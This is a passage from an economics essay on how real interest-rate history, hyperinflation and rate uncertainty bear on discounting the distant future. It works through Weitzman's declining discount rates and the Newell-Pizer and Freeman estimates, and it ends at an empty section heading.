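They then use a statistical forecast to estimate the inflation people expected, and count a year as a surprise if inflation was more than two standard errors above the forecast. Only 15% to 28% of the years with negative real rates were surprise years. They conclude that repression mattered more than surprise, except in the 1970s.

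This test probably understates the role of surprise. In the United States and Sweden, the average real rate was so close to zero that a small forecasting error could make it negative, and a threshold of two standard errors misses small errors. Reinhart and Sbrancia report that even with a threshold of one standard error, surprises were not the main cause. But they attribute whatever surprise doesn't explain to repression, and there are other possible causes.

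They also argue that low rates during the fast growth of 1945 to 1980 are evidence of restrictions on lending, because a basic growth model predicts high rates when growth is fast. But real rates and growth have moved in opposite directions for much of the past seven centuries, which weakens this argument.

### What the discussants objected to

Ignazio Visco of the Bank of Italy commented on an earlier version of the study, which covered ten countries. He agreed that real rates had been low and regulation widespread, but pointed out that Reinhart and Sbrancia had not tested whether regulation caused the low rates. He doubted that it was the only cause.

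His figures for Italy suggest how far inflation could exceed what lenders expected. The real rate on Italian public debt averaged about -6.5% from 1973 to 1982, and unexpected inflation, estimated from surveys, was about 4% a year. If both figures are right, lenders expected to lose about 2.5% a year, and unexpected inflation caused the rest of their loss.

Alan Taylor, then at the University of California and Morgan Stanley, objected to the study's count of years with negative real rates. Yearly inflation is noisy, and more noise makes more years negative even if the average return stays the same. Taylor would have preferred three-year or five-year averages. The count also leaves out years when inflation was lower than expected and lenders gained.

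Taylor also questioned whether governments had set out to reduce their debts in this way. Real rates on Treasury bills were clearly negative mainly just after the war and in the 1970s. In the early 1970s, debts were near their lowest levels relative to output, so governments had little reason to inflate them away. The usual explanation for that decade's inflation is that central banks made mistakes after the system of fixed exchange rates broke down.

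The most important objection for discounting is that fearful lenders may have knowingly accepted some of the negative rates. After a depression and a world war, or during the oil shocks of the 1970s, they might have taken a small expected loss in return for safety. Taylor compares a safe bond with a safe deposit box, for which people willingly pay a fee. Taylor offers this as a possibility that still needs testing, and nobody in the exchange measured how much of the record it explains.

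The postwar figures are therefore good evidence that a fund invested in government bonds could lose purchasing power for decades, but much weaker evidence that the public was content with such returns.

### A trillionfold rise in prices

Germany's hyperinflation is the most extreme case in the fourteen-country data. MoneyMuseum reports that consumer prices were about 685 times their 1913 level in December 1922 and 1.2 trillion times that level a year later. Bread prices imply a similar total increase. A kilogram of rye bread in Berlin cost 163 marks on January 3, 1923 and 233 billion marks on November 19, according to Historisches Lexikon Bayerns' *Inflation, 1914-1923*. Multiplying that 1.4-billionfold rise by the 685-fold rise in consumer prices from 1913 to December 1922 gives about a trillion.

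A dollar cost 4.2 marks just before the First World War and 4.2 trillion marks in November 1923, according to Liberty Street Economics (2023), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The blog describes the inflation as "both surprising and extremely high".

Prices rose about 10<sup>12</sup>-fold over the life of a ten-year bond bought at the end of 1913. The natural logarithm of 10<sup>12</sup> is 27.6, so inflation averaged 276% a year in log terms. Subtracting 4% or 5% for interest leaves a real rate of about -270% a year.

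A simplified German record since 1820 shows how this affects an average. In it, eighteen decades have a real rate of 4% and one has a rate of -270%. The average is -10.4%, close to the -10.7% that Farmer and colleagues found for Germany. With the exact ratio, the bad decade counts as a loss of 93% a year and the average is only about -1%, although the bondholder's loss is the same in both cases.

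The five researchers average discount factors instead of rates, for reasons the next section explains, and this makes the bad decade even more important. The ten-year discount factor is 0.67 in an ordinary decade and about 530 billion in the bad one. The average is

$$\frac{18 \times e^{-0.4} + e^{27}}{19} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{10}$$

Taken literally, the result would mean that a loaf of bread due in ten years is worth 28 billion loaves today. The eighteen ordinary decades together contribute only about 12 to a sum of 530 billion, so they have almost no effect on the result.

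The long-run rate, which Farmer and colleagues' model gives for very distant dates, is just as sensitive. Using all years, they estimated it at -160% for Germany. When they divided the German record into four equal parts, the estimates ranged from -540% to 3.9%.

Perelló and colleagues later fitted the same kind of model to the full German series with a different statistical method and got about -4,094%. Using only data from March 1946 onward, they got 3.4%. The two full-series estimates differ by thousands of percentage points, so neither usefully measures how Germans valued the future. The 3.4% is plausible, but it depends on leaving out the hyperinflation, the most important event in the series.

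### The case for leaving hyperinflations out

Farmer and colleagues don't recommend using the German figure. They write that hyperinflation "should probably be regarded as an aberration" because people abandon government bonds for land and gold when it happens. The bond rate minus inflation is then a return that few people still rely on, and the true real rate is probably higher. In the later paper, Perelló and colleagues write more cautiously that there is "some validity" to this treatment.

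Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper) Inflation*, found that Germany's inflation greatly reduced the real burden of companies' debts and the number of bankruptcies. Companies that owed more at the start did better than others in share value and employment. Part of what lenders lost therefore went to the owners of the companies that had borrowed from them. A fund that owned factories would almost certainly have kept far more of its value than one that held bonds.

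How much more purchasing power an asset kept than the bond makes a large difference. The table uses the nineteen decades again, but replaces the bond in the bad decade with an asset that keeps a given share of its purchasing power. The last column is the constant yearly rate that gives the same average discount factor over ten years.

| Share kept through the bad decade | Discount factor for that decade | Average discount factor | Equivalent yearly rate |
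|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing (government bonds) | 530 billion | 28 billion | -241% |
| 1% | 100 | 5.9 | -17.7% |
| 10% | 10 | 1.16 | -1.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.74 | 3.0% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 | 3.7% |

If savers kept half of their wealth through the bad decade, the rate falls from 4% to 3%, which is believable. It turns negative only if they kept less than about 14%. The argument about land and gold therefore justifies replacing the bond return in a hyperinflation with the return on what people held instead. Deleting the decade would go too far, because it assumes that those assets did as well as bonds do in normal times. Farmer and colleagues give no figures for land or gold.

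### The case for keeping them in

Excluding monetary collapses from the historical record leaves only the monetary systems that survived. A German saver in 1913 could not have known that Germany would later be one of the excluded cases. Someone choosing a discount rate for 2126 is in the same position, because nobody knows which of today's currencies will last that long.

Moving into land and gold is also harder than the aberration argument implies. Governments have banned private ownership of gold, restricted foreign investment and required pension funds to hold government bonds. Savers who can't avoid these rules get the bond return. A public fund set up to pay for flood damage a century from now would be an obvious target for such rules.

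The way Farmer and colleagues group countries adds to the problem. Their estimate of about 2% is an average over nine "stable" countries, defined as those with a positive estimated long-run rate, so it has to be positive. They also describe the nine as countries that never faced a destabilizing hyperinflation, but that doesn't explain all the exclusions. Spain is among the five excluded countries, with a long-run rate of -6.4%, although its real rate averaged only -3.0% in its negative years, far milder than hyperinflation would produce.

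Argentina is among the nine stable countries, with a long-run rate of 1.1%. Its real rate data stop at about 1950, before its worst inflation. In Reinhart and Sbrancia's figures for 1945 to 1980, the real rate on Argentine government debt averaged -21.5%. Whether a country counts as stable therefore depends partly on when its data end.

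## Why uncertain rates lower the discount rate for the distant future

Nobody knows what real interest rates will be over the next century. This uncertainty is itself a reason to discount distant benefits at less than the average rate, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998).

Weitzman started from a common unease about constant discount rates. At 4% a year, a catastrophe 400 years from now counts less than 2% as much as the same one 300 years from now, yet most people would see the two as about equally remote. His solution keeps ordinary compound interest but treats the rate as unknown.

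### Averaging discount factors

Suppose a bond will pay $1 million of purchasing power in 100 years. Tomorrow everyone will learn the real interest rate for the whole century, which is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The bond will then be worth $367,879 if the rate is 1% and $912 if it is 7%. The average is $184,396, so a buyer who doesn't mind risk would pay that much today.

Averaging the two rates first and then discounting at 4% gives only $18,316, about a tenth as much. Weitzman's central point is that the average should be taken over discount factors, not over rates. If rate $r_j$ has probability $p_j$, the certainty-equivalent discount rate for a date t years ahead is

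$$r(t) = -\frac{1}{t} \ln \sum_j p_j e^{-r_j t}$$

The table applies this formula to $1 million due at different dates.

| Due in | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average value | Certainty-equivalent rate | Value at a constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $990,050 | $932,394 | $961,222 | 4.0% | $960,789 |
| 30 years | $740,818 | $122,456 | $431,637 | 2.8% | $301,194 |
| 100 years | $367,879 | $912 | $184,396 | 1.7% | $18,316 |
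| 200 years | $135,335 | $0.83 | $67,668 | 1.3% | $335 |
| 400 years | $18,316 | under 1 cent | $9,158 | 1.2% | $0.11 |

The example comes from *Declining discount rates and the 'Fisher Effect'* (Freeman, Groom and colleagues, 2015). The paper gives 1.7% for 200 years, but the formula gives 1.3% for 200 years and 1.7% for 100.

The rate falls because compounding shrinks the high-rate future's share of the average. The two possibilities contribute almost equally at one year, but the 1% case supplies 99.8% of the total at 100 years. Weitzman proves the general result in the same way, by showing that the weight of any other future shrinks toward zero relative to that of the lowest-rate future as the horizon grows. The long-run rate, r∞, is therefore the lowest possible rate. This also removes most of the original unease, since a catastrophe in 400 years now counts 37% as much as one in 300 years.

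An unlikely low rate takes much longer to dominate. Once the high-rate case contributes almost nothing to the expected discount factor, the certainty-equivalent rate is roughly the low rate plus $\ln(1/p)/t$, where p is the probability of the low rate and t is the number of years. If the rate has a 1-in-100 chance of being 1% and is otherwise 7%, the certainty-equivalent rate is still 5.4% at 100 years and 3.3% at 200. The lowest possible rate is therefore a poor guide to discounting over a century unless it is reasonably likely.

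The present value also depends on when the uncertainty starts. Weitzman considers a near future with a known rate, followed by a distant future with an unknown one. If the rate is 4% for the first 50 years and then turns out to be 1% or 7%, $1 million due in 150 years is worth about $25,000 today. It would be worth $112,000 if the uncertainty began immediately, and $2,500 at a constant 4%.

With a continuous range of possible rates, the decline can go all the way to zero. Brody and Hughston (2013), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, consider rates spread from zero upward, with lower rates more likely (an exponential distribution). If the average rate is L, the discount factor is

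$$D(t) = \frac{1}{1 + Lt}$$

If the uncertain discount rate averages 4%, $1 million is worth $200,000 today if due in 100 years and about $59,000 if due in 400. Constant rates of 1.6% and 0.7%, respectively, would give the same values.

The source of the uncertainty affects how fast the discount rate falls. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) treats pure time preference δ and the parameter η in the Ramsey formula as separate unknowns, each with a gamma distribution. The rate then falls more slowly than if the total, δ + ηg, had a single gamma distribution with the same average and variance. Suppose δ averages 1% and ηg averages 3%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. After 400 years, the discount factor is falling by 1.5% a year, compared with 1.3% under the single distribution, which is a modest difference.

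### When one of the possible rates is negative

Now suppose the rate is equally likely to be -1% or 5%. The average is 2%, but the certainty-equivalent rate is 0.8% at 30 years, -0.3% at 100 and -0.65% at 200. $1 million due in 100 years is worth $1.36 million today, and the same sum due in 200 years is worth $3.69 million. At a constant 2%, these values would be about $135,000 and $18,000.

The discount factor falls for the first 27 years and then rises. After about 68 years it exceeds 1, so a benefit received later than that is worth more than the same benefit today.

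The present value of $1 a year for ever is the sum of the discount factors for all future years, which is about $50 at a constant 2% rate. If there is any chance of a permanent -1% rate, the discount factors eventually grow and the sum is infinite. A one-in-a-million chance is enough, although that possibility alone would take about 1,400 years to push the discount factor above 1. Any finite cost would then be worth paying for the smallest permanent benefit, so present values could not be used to rank permanent projects.

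Weitzman avoids this by requiring every possible long-run rate to be zero or higher, although the algebra of the proof works without that condition. Brody and Hughston also get a long-run rate that can't be negative, by assuming instead that the present value of a payment shrinks toward zero as its date moves further into the future. Neither restriction comes from interest-rate data.

Vermeylen (2013) offers an economic reason for a floor under the discount rate. If humanity survives, consumption per person cannot shrink forever, so its lowest lasting growth rate is zero. Under the Ramsey formula, the lowest lasting discount rate is then δ, which Vermeylen puts close to zero. This argument is persuasive for the very long run, because consumption that shrank by 1% a year would fall to 0.7% of its starting level after 500 years. It is less persuasive for a century or two, because real interest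 rates have averaged below zero for more than 20 years at a time, and over the past seven centuries they have not followed growth in the way the Ramsey formula predicts.

### Why persistence matters

In the 1% or 7% example, the rate never changes once people learn it. If a new rate is instead drawn every year, again with equal odds, years with high and low rates largely cancel out, and the certainty-equivalent rate is 3.96% at every horizon. The table shows cases between these extremes for $1 million due in 100 years.

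| How long each rate lasts | Certainty-equivalent rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0% | $19,000 |
| 10 years | 3.6% | $29,000 |
| 25 years | 3.0% | $51,000 |
| 50 years | 2.3% | $101,000 |
| The whole century | 1.7% | $184,000 |

In all five rows the rate is 1% half the time on average, so counting low-rate years can't distinguish between them. If each rate lasts 50 years, the equivalent rate stays at about 2.3% at longer horizons too. It never gets near 1%, because an unbroken run of 1% periods becomes less likely as the horizon lengthens.

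Gollier (2009), in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?*, finds the same contrast in a model where people are risk-averse and choose how much to save. The discount rate falls with the horizon if a single shock permanently changes the return on capital, but it is the same at every horizon if the shocks are independent from year to year. In the second case, risk aversion lowers the rate by the same amount at every horizon.

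Even if rates return to an average, nobody knows exactly what that average is, and an error in estimating it doesn't fade with time. Weitzman credits this point to the economist Andrew Metrick. It is a good answer to the finding by Rogoff and colleagues that departures from trend had a half-life of only about two years in most periods, which seems to be a problem for Weitzman's argument. If the true average is equally likely to be 2% or 4%, and there are no yearly fluctuations, the equivalent rate is 2.6% at 100 years and 2.3% at 200, instead of 3%.

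Weitzman also doubts that the past average must hold in future. Computers and airplanes were almost unimaginable a century before they appeared. The next century could bring another such technology or a long disappointment, and returns on capital would be very different in each case. If low rates can last a very long time but not forever, Weitzman expects the result to hold approximately for the coming centuries and to fail over millennia.

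### Long-run rates can never fall

Finance theorists had already found a more general version of Weitzman's result for zero-coupon bonds, which make a single payment at maturity. The yield on such a bond is the certainty-equivalent rate for that maturity. As maturity lengthens, the yield approaches the long-run rate r∞. Dybvig, Ingersoll and Ross (1996), in *Long forward and zero-coupon rates can never fall*, proved that r∞ can never fall if nobody can make a riskless profit.

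To see why, suppose r∞ is 4% today and might be 1% tomorrow. If it fell to 1%, the price of a bond due in 1,000 years would rise about 10 trillion times, so a thousandth of a cent invested today would become about $100 million. At longer maturities, a smaller investment could bring a larger gain, and in the limit buyers would get a free chance at an enormous gain. They would therefore bid up the price today until r∞ was no higher than 1%, the lowest value it could take tomorrow.

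Farmer and colleagues point out that Weitzman's example is a special case of this theorem, which holds whether or not rates are persistent. Uncertainty about tomorrow's r∞ lowers today's r∞ to the lowest value it could take tomorrow. But if rates are redrawn every year, r∞ will be the same tomorrow as today, so the theorem implies no reduction.

In *A General Proof of the Dybvig-Ingersoll-Ross-Theorem*, Hubalek, Klein and Teichmann found that the original proof relied on a hidden assumption that some interest-rate models violate. They proved the theorem without it, and their proof allows negative rates.

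Yields on bonds with a fixed maturity can still fall. *On the Dybvig-Ingersoll-Ross Theorem* (2009) shows that for very long bonds the largest possible fall shrinks in proportion to one over the maturity. In the 1% or 7% example, if the rate turns out to be 1%, the 100-year yield drops from 1.69% to 1%, while the 400-year yield drops from 1.17% to 1%.

The theorem's practical importance is doubtful. It depends on traders exploiting mispriced bonds, and nobody trades bonds that mature in 1,000 years. Gollier calls such arguments "mostly useless" for distant horizons. Brody and Hughston object instead that a long-run rate that can never fall can't respond to bad news. They would set r∞ to zero and use discount factors that fall more slowly than any constant positive rate implies, as in their formula above.

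### A random walk and a discount factor that falls very slowly

Farmer and Geanakoplos studied an extreme case of persistence in 2009. In their model, the interest rate is multiplied or divided by the same factor each year with equal odds. From 4%, for example, it might go to 5% or 3.2%. It never becomes negative, but it has no average to return to. As Farmer and colleagues report, the discount factor for large t is approximately

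$$D(t) \approx \frac{K}{\sqrt{t}}$$

where K is a constant. The long-run rate is zero, which is below every rate that can occur in the model.

The square root comes from the paths on which rates fall close to zero and stay there, so that a distant payment keeps most of its value. The chance that a random walk stays on one side of a given level for t years shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, and these paths eventually account for almost all of the average present value.

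Quadrupling the horizon therefore only halves the discount factor. At a constant 2% rate, by contrast, going from 100 to 400 years divides it by about 400. A permanent benefit has unlimited value in this model even though rates never go below zero, because the sum of $1/\sqrt{t}$ over T years is about $2\sqrt{T}$, which grows without limit.

The model probably exaggerates the effect, since historical evidence suggests that rates return to a trend. It also excludes negative rates, which have been common. Farmer and colleagues therefore used the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model, which allows both negative rates and a return to trend.

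### The Weitzman-Gollier puzzle

The main objection is that averaging future values instead of present values reverses the conclusion. The economist Christian Gollier made this objection in *Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy* (2003), using the example of a project that returns a guaranteed 1% a year when capital elsewhere will return either 0% or 5%, with equal odds.

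Over 200 years, $1 in the project grows to about $7.30. In the capital market it becomes either $1 or about $17,300 with equal probability, which averages about $8,650. That is nearly 1,200 times the project's payoff (Gollier's ratio of 2,363 leaves out the one-half probability). Someone who cares only about the average amount in 200 years would reject the project.

Under Weitzman's method, the same person would accept it. The $7.30 is worth $7.30 today if the rate is 0% and almost nothing if it is 5%, so its average present value is about $3.65 for each dollar spent.

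If the rate could be either 1% or 7%, averaging future values gives an equivalent rate that rises toward 7%: 5.2% at 30 years, 6.3% at 100 and 6.7% at 200. By this method, $1 million due in 100 years is worth about $1,800 today, compared with $184,000 if present values are averaged.

Gollier traced the difference to who bears the risk. If the present generation invests a fixed sum, its descendants get whatever the market yields. If it promises its descendants a fixed sum, it must invest more when the rate turns out to be low, so it bears the risk itself. At the time, he thought both methods were wrong because neither was based on people's preferences.

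Hepburn and Groom replied in *Gamma discounting and expected net future value* (2007) that both were right, because the rate depends on the date at which the planner values the project. Freeman objected in *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (2009) that this gives no way to choose the date.

### How Gollier and Weitzman resolved it

In *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, Gollier and Weitzman (2010) showed that the two methods agree once each extra dollar is weighted by how much good it does. An extra dollar does less good in a future where capital has earned 7% for a century, because people there are very rich. Averaging future dollars without this weighting lets the richest future dominate the result.

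In their model, people decide on a small, safe project just before they learn the permanent rate of return r. They then choose the best possible plan for consumption at every later date. Under the best plan, moving a little consumption between today and date t brings no gain, so

$$u'_0 = e^{rt} u'_t$$

Here $u'_0$ and $u'_t$ are the good that one extra unit of consumption does today and at date t. The project is worthwhile if the expected good from its benefit exceeds the expected good lost through its cost. With this equation, Gollier and Weitzman can express both sides in today's consumption, as Weitzman did, or in future consumption, as Gollier did. Each choice requires a different adjustment to the probabilities, but both give the same discount rate.

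The simplest case is logarithmic utility, in which η is 1. People then consume the same amount today whichever rate they learn, so Weitzman's method needs no adjustment, but Gollier's does. In the example with a rate of 1% or 7% over 100 years, an extra dollar does so little good in the 7% future that the weight on that future falls from 50% to about 0.25%. A dollar invested today grows to $2.72 at 1% and $1,097 at 7%, and the average using the adjusted weights is $5.42. A dollar due in 100 years is therefore worth $1/5.42, or 18.4 cents, today, the same as in Weitzman's calculation.

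Gollier shows that Weitzman's original formula gives too high a rate when η is above 1. People who learn that returns are high feel richer and consume more today, so the low-rate scenario gets extra weight even in present-value terms. With η at 2 and δ at 1%, people in the model consume almost four times as much today if the rate is 7% as they do if it is 1%. $1 million due in 100 years is then worth about $346,000, and the equivalent rate is 1.1% instead of 1.7%. When η is below 1, the formula gives too low a rate. In both cases, the rate still falls toward the lowest possible value as the horizon lengthens.

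The resolution doesn't depend entirely on risk aversion, since Freeman gets Weitzman's answer with a planner who is neutral toward risk but prefers to spread consumption evenly over time. If this planner uses the future-value method, they may reject projects that would raise expected well-being. *Discounting the Long-Distant Future* (2008) is more critical of Weitzman's method but concludes that plausible risk aversion still justifies a declining rate.

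The puzzle is therefore a weak reason to reject declining rates, but its resolution depends on strong assumptions. Part of the uncertainty about the rate must be permanent. The model also assumes that one representative person plans consumption across all future dates, whereas real generations can't trade with descendants who don't yet exist. If the present generation saves too little, the condition that makes the two methods agree no longer holds, and it matters again who bears the risk.

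The benefit must also be unrelated to the rate. For example, a sea wall may protect far more property in a rich, high-return future than in a poor one. Its largest benefits then come in the future that gets the least weight, so applying the low rate to the wall's average benefit would overstate the wall's value.

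## Estimates that left out negative rates, and the official rules built on them

How far uncertainty lowers the discount rate depends on how long high and low rates last, which has to be estimated from data. The most influential estimate is in *Discounting the distant future* (2003), by Richard Newell and William Pizer of Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. They calculated that uncertainty about future rates raises the value of avoiding a ton of carbon emissions from $5.7 to between $6.5 and $10.4. Their model ruled out negative rates, and three quarters of the interest rates they treated as real were nominal.

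### Two centuries of bond yields

Newell and Pizer collected yields on long-term American government bonds for every year from 1798 to 1999, mostly from Sidney Homer and Richard Sylla's *A History of Interest Rates*. They used municipal bonds for periods when federal bonds were scarce or banking rules distorted their prices. From 1950 onward they subtracted expected inflation, taken from the Livingston Survey, a poll of economists. They did not adjust the earlier yields for inflation. They then smoothed the series with a three-year moving average.

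They fitted two models to the logarithm of the rate. In the mean-reverting model,

$$\ln r_t = \ln \bar{r} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\bar{r}$ is a long-run average that nobody knows exactly and $\varepsilon_t$ is the departure from it. Each year's departure depends on the previous three years' departures plus a new shock, and it eventually fades. The random-walk model replaces $\bar{r}$ with the starting rate and assumes that shocks never fade.

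The data were not enough to tell which model was right. The estimate of persistence was 0.976, with a standard error of 0.011, which means that 97.6% of a departure remains after one year and about half remains after 29 years. The test could not reject a persistence of 1, at which a departure never fades. Both values imply much slower decay than the half-lives of two to seven years that Rogoff and colleagues later found in seven centuries of data.

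To turn the models into discount rates, Newell and Pizer simulated 100,000 interest rate paths for each model, starting at 4% in 2000 and running for 400 years. Each path had its own shocks and its own randomly drawn parameters, which allow for estimation error. They calculated the discount factors along each path and averaged them. The table shows what these averages imply for $1 million, with 4% compounded yearly.

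| Due in | Constant 4% | Mean-reverting model | Random-walk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | $19,800 | $26,100 | $50,900 |
| 200 years | $392 | $1,000 | $15,400 |
| 400 years | $0.15 | $20 | $6,600 |

Newell and Pizer report their results as forward rates. A forward rate applies to a single future year, such as from year 100 to year 101, so it falls faster than the constant rate that would give the same value over the whole period. In the random-walk model, the forward rate is 2% after 100 years, 1% after 200 and 0.5% after 300. Discounting over the whole first century in that model is equivalent to using a constant rate of about 3%. In the mean-reverting model, the forward rate stays above 3% for 200 years and takes 400 to reach 1%.

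They preferred the random walk. When they fitted both models to 19th-century data only, the actual rate dropped below the mean-reverting model's 95% range in the late 1930s and stayed there for ten years. But that is one episode, and for much of it the Federal Reserve was holding Treasury yields down. Their calculation of the odds is less decisive. Someone who initially thought the two models equally likely should give the random walk a 59% probability after seeing the data, and someone who initially gave it 20% should raise that to 26%.

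### The value of a ton of carbon

Newell and Pizer used Nordhaus's DICE model to estimate the damage that one extra ton of carbon emitted in 2000 would do in each of the next 400 years, then discounted that damage in nine ways. The values are in 1989 dollars per ton of carbon, and a ton of carbon makes about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide.

| Starting rate | Constant rate | Mean-reverting model | Random-walk model |
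|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $21.73 | $23.32 | $33.84 |
| 4% | $5.74 | $6.52 | $10.44 |
| 7% | $1.48 | $1.79 | $2.88 |

With a starting rate of 4%, the random walk model multiplies the present value of a payment due in 200 years by 39, but that of avoided carbon by only 1.8. The effect on carbon is smaller because most of its present value comes from damage avoided in the nearer decades, when uncertainty about interest rates has had little time to build up.

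The starting rate matters more than the uncertainty. A constant 2% rate gives a carbon value nearly four times as high as a constant 4% rate. Newell and Pizer chose 4% because it was close to the average in their data, both over 200 years and over the last 20. The bond rate in 2000 was about 3%, but they expected it to rise.

### How the negative rates disappeared

Negative rates dropped out of the data because Newell and Pizer assumed that before 1950 lenders expected no inflation. Their real rate for those years is therefore the nominal yield. In 1946 that yield was above 2%, while Reinhart and Sbrancia put the real rate on American government debt at -13.6%. In the later years, smoothing removed most of the remaining negative rates. Freeman and colleagues compared the series with other data on real rates and found that it lacked periods of negative rates at the start of the 20th century,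 around the outbreak of the Second World War, and around 1970.

Newell and Pizer reasonably defend the assumption of zero expected inflation in the appendix to their working paper. American consumer prices were no higher in 1940 than in 1800, because falling prices had offset each wartime inflation. Bond yields barely moved when prices jumped, which suggests that lenders expected the jump to reverse. Even after the inflation of the 1940s, many people thought the deflation of the 1930s would return. (The working paper starts subtracting inflation in 1955, not 1950.) So the series may be a fair guide to the real return lenders expected, but it is a poor guide to what a fund invested in bonds would have earned.

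The logarithm then kept negative rates out of the simulations. In a model of logs, shocks multiply the rate instead of adding to it, so it can halve from 4% to 2% and from 2% to 1% but never gets to zero. Newell and Pizer gave three reasons for this choice:

- Homer and Sylla's history contained no negative rates.
- Common sense about time preference made persistently negative rates unlikely.
- The logged data passed a test for a normal distribution, which the unlogged data failed.

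The weakest of these arguments is the appeal to Homer and Sylla, whose book is a history of nominal rates. Nominal rates hardly ever went below zero before the 21st century, since a lender could keep the cash, so the absence of negative nominal rates is not evidence about real rates. The statistical test has a similar problem, because Newell and Pizer ran it on a series that already had no negative rates. Common sense about time preference is a better argument, but under the Ramsey formula a long fall in consumption can outweigh a positive δ.

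Newell and Pizer called the exclusion of negative rates "relatively uncontroversial" and considered brief fluctuations irrelevant over centuries. But when they ran the mean-reverting model without logs, which allowed negative rates, the forward rate fell to 1% after 210 years instead of almost 400. In the working paper, an unlogged model with persistence fixed at 1 gave negative forward rates after 130 years. If negative rates can last, excluding them made Newell and Pizer's estimates of distant benefits too low.

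### A more flexible model of the same data

Groom, Koundouri, Panopoulou and Pantelidis (2007) tested how much the choice of statistical model mattered by applying several models to Newell and Pizer's series. Their preferred model for the United States let both the persistence of rates and the size of the shocks change over time. Freeman and colleagues report that it raised the carbon value to $14.4, more than double the mean-reverting estimate from the same 202 observations.

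In a 2015 paper, three of those four researchers and Mark Freeman identified the flaw in the data they had all been using. The series is nominal before 1950 and real afterward, and the persistence comes from the nominal part, which Freeman and colleagues put at roughly the first three quarters of the series.

The tests rejected a random walk in the unsmoothed data for the years after 1949 but not for the years before 1950. In data smoothed with the three-year moving average, they did not reject it for either period, so the smoothing was creating some of the persistence that Newell and Pizer set out to measure.

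They also checked how closely rates correlated with rates ten years later. The correlation was 0.57 in Newell and Pizer's series and 0.62 for nominal rates in a separate data set, but only 0.14 for real rates. At gaps of one to five years, real rates looked about as persistent as Newell and Pizer's series, partly because they were calculated with inflation averaged over ten years, so neighboring values share most of the same inflation data. Ten years is the shortest gap without overlap.

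This could have overturned the result. If real rates return quickly to a known average, discount rates hardly fall as the horizon lengthens, and the carbon value drops back toward $5.7.

### Modeling interest and inflation together

Freeman and colleagues replaced the mixed series with separate ones for nominal ten-year yields and for inflation. Their model has two equations:

$$y_t = r + \theta x_t + u_t$$

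$$x_t = x_{t-1} + v_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the nominal yield and $x_t$ is average inflation over ten years, which stands in for the inflation lenders expected. The nominal yield rises by θ percentage points when inflation rises by one, and if θ is 1, r is the average real rate. Inflation and the nominal yield both wander without any normal level, but the link between them keeps them from drifting apart, a property statisticians call co-integration. The errors u and v can persist and influence each other.

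The simulation then went as follows:

1. They drew random shocks to interest rates and inflation.
2. They drew random values for r, θ and the persistence of the errors, to reflect how imprecise the estimates were.
3. They generated a 400-year path for the nominal rate and another for inflation, and subtracted one from the other to get the real rate.
4. They threw away the whole path if the real rate ever fell below -4.15% or rose above 10%, the extremes in their historical data.
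5. They repeated this until they had 300,000 paths, then averaged the discount factors.

Real rates could now be negative, within limits. The limits exclude explosive paths, but using them means assuming that real rates over the next 400 years will be no more extreme than those of the past two centuries of American history.

They estimated the link between interest and inflation in five ways, and the estimates of θ ranged from 0.29 to 2.26. Their preferred method, which did best in simulated data and in forecasting, gave a θ of 0.82 and an r of 3.2%. All five schedules were nevertheless similar. Starting from 4%, the forward rate is below 3% after 25 years, below 2% after 170 and below 1% after 400. In the preferred version, it is 0.5% after 400 years.

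Uncertainty about the average rate probably explains much of why the decline survived even though real rates are not very persistent. In a simplified version of the model, that uncertainty lowers the forward rate by the horizon times the variance of the estimated average. Newell and Pizer's simple model had a standard error of 0.52 percentage points for the average, which lowers the rate by only about 0.3 points after 100 years. The preferred estimate of Freeman and colleagues has a standard error of 1.34 points, which lowers the rate by about 1.8 points at the same horizon, before the limits on extreme paths reduce the effect.

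The other source is θ. Subtracting inflation from the first equation leaves a real rate of $r + (\theta - 1)x_t + u_t$. Unless θ is exactly 1, part of inflation's permanent drift carries over into the real rate. With a θ of 0.82 and an r of 3.2%, the real rate tends toward 2.8% when inflation is 2% but toward 1.4% when inflation is 10%. The standard error of θ is 0.49, so the data are also compatible with a θ of 1, which would eliminate this effect. The schedule therefore depends more on the uncertainty that remains, after two centuries of data, about the average rate and its link to inflation than on observed swings in real rates.

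### Carbon, nuclear waste and teenage obesity

Freeman and colleagues applied each schedule to three public problems: carbon emissions, the cost of decommissioning British nuclear sites after a delay of 50 years, and the cost in middle age of being obese at 14.

| Discounting method | Carbon, per ton | Nuclear decommissioning | Teenage obesity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 4% | $5.7 | $5.8 billion | $15.9 million |
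| Newell and Pizer, mean-reverting | $6.5 | $6.6 billion | $16.5 million |
| Newell and Pizer, random walk | $10.4 | $9.0 billion | $17.4 million |
| British Treasury schedule | $10.5 | $10.2 billion | $20.2 million |
| Freeman and colleagues | $14.2 | $13.5 billion | $23.2 million |
| Groom and co-authors (2007) | $14.4 | $14.6 billion | $24.9 million |
| Constant 2.5% | $15.1 | $15.5 billion | $27.5 million |

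Their carbon value of $14.2 lies between the earlier estimates because the discount rates differ in the first few decades. Newell and Pizer's random-walk discount factors imply a forward rate that takes about 50 years to reach 3%, while the new schedule is below 3% by year 25. A lower rate early on raises the value of everything that comes later, so the new estimate is higher than Newell and Pizer's. It is slightly lower than the 2007 estimate because the new schedule has higher rates at short horizons.

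Freeman and colleagues found this agreement surprising and "perhaps heartening". It is somewhat reassuring, but the corrections probably worked in opposite directions. Removing the false persistence should raise discount rates, while allowing negative rates and a very uncertain average should lower them. These effects nearly cancel in American data, but that is no reason to expect the same elsewhere. The carbon figures are only illustrative, as the authors note, because the damage estimates come from a model with its own discounting assumptions.

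### Szekeres's objection

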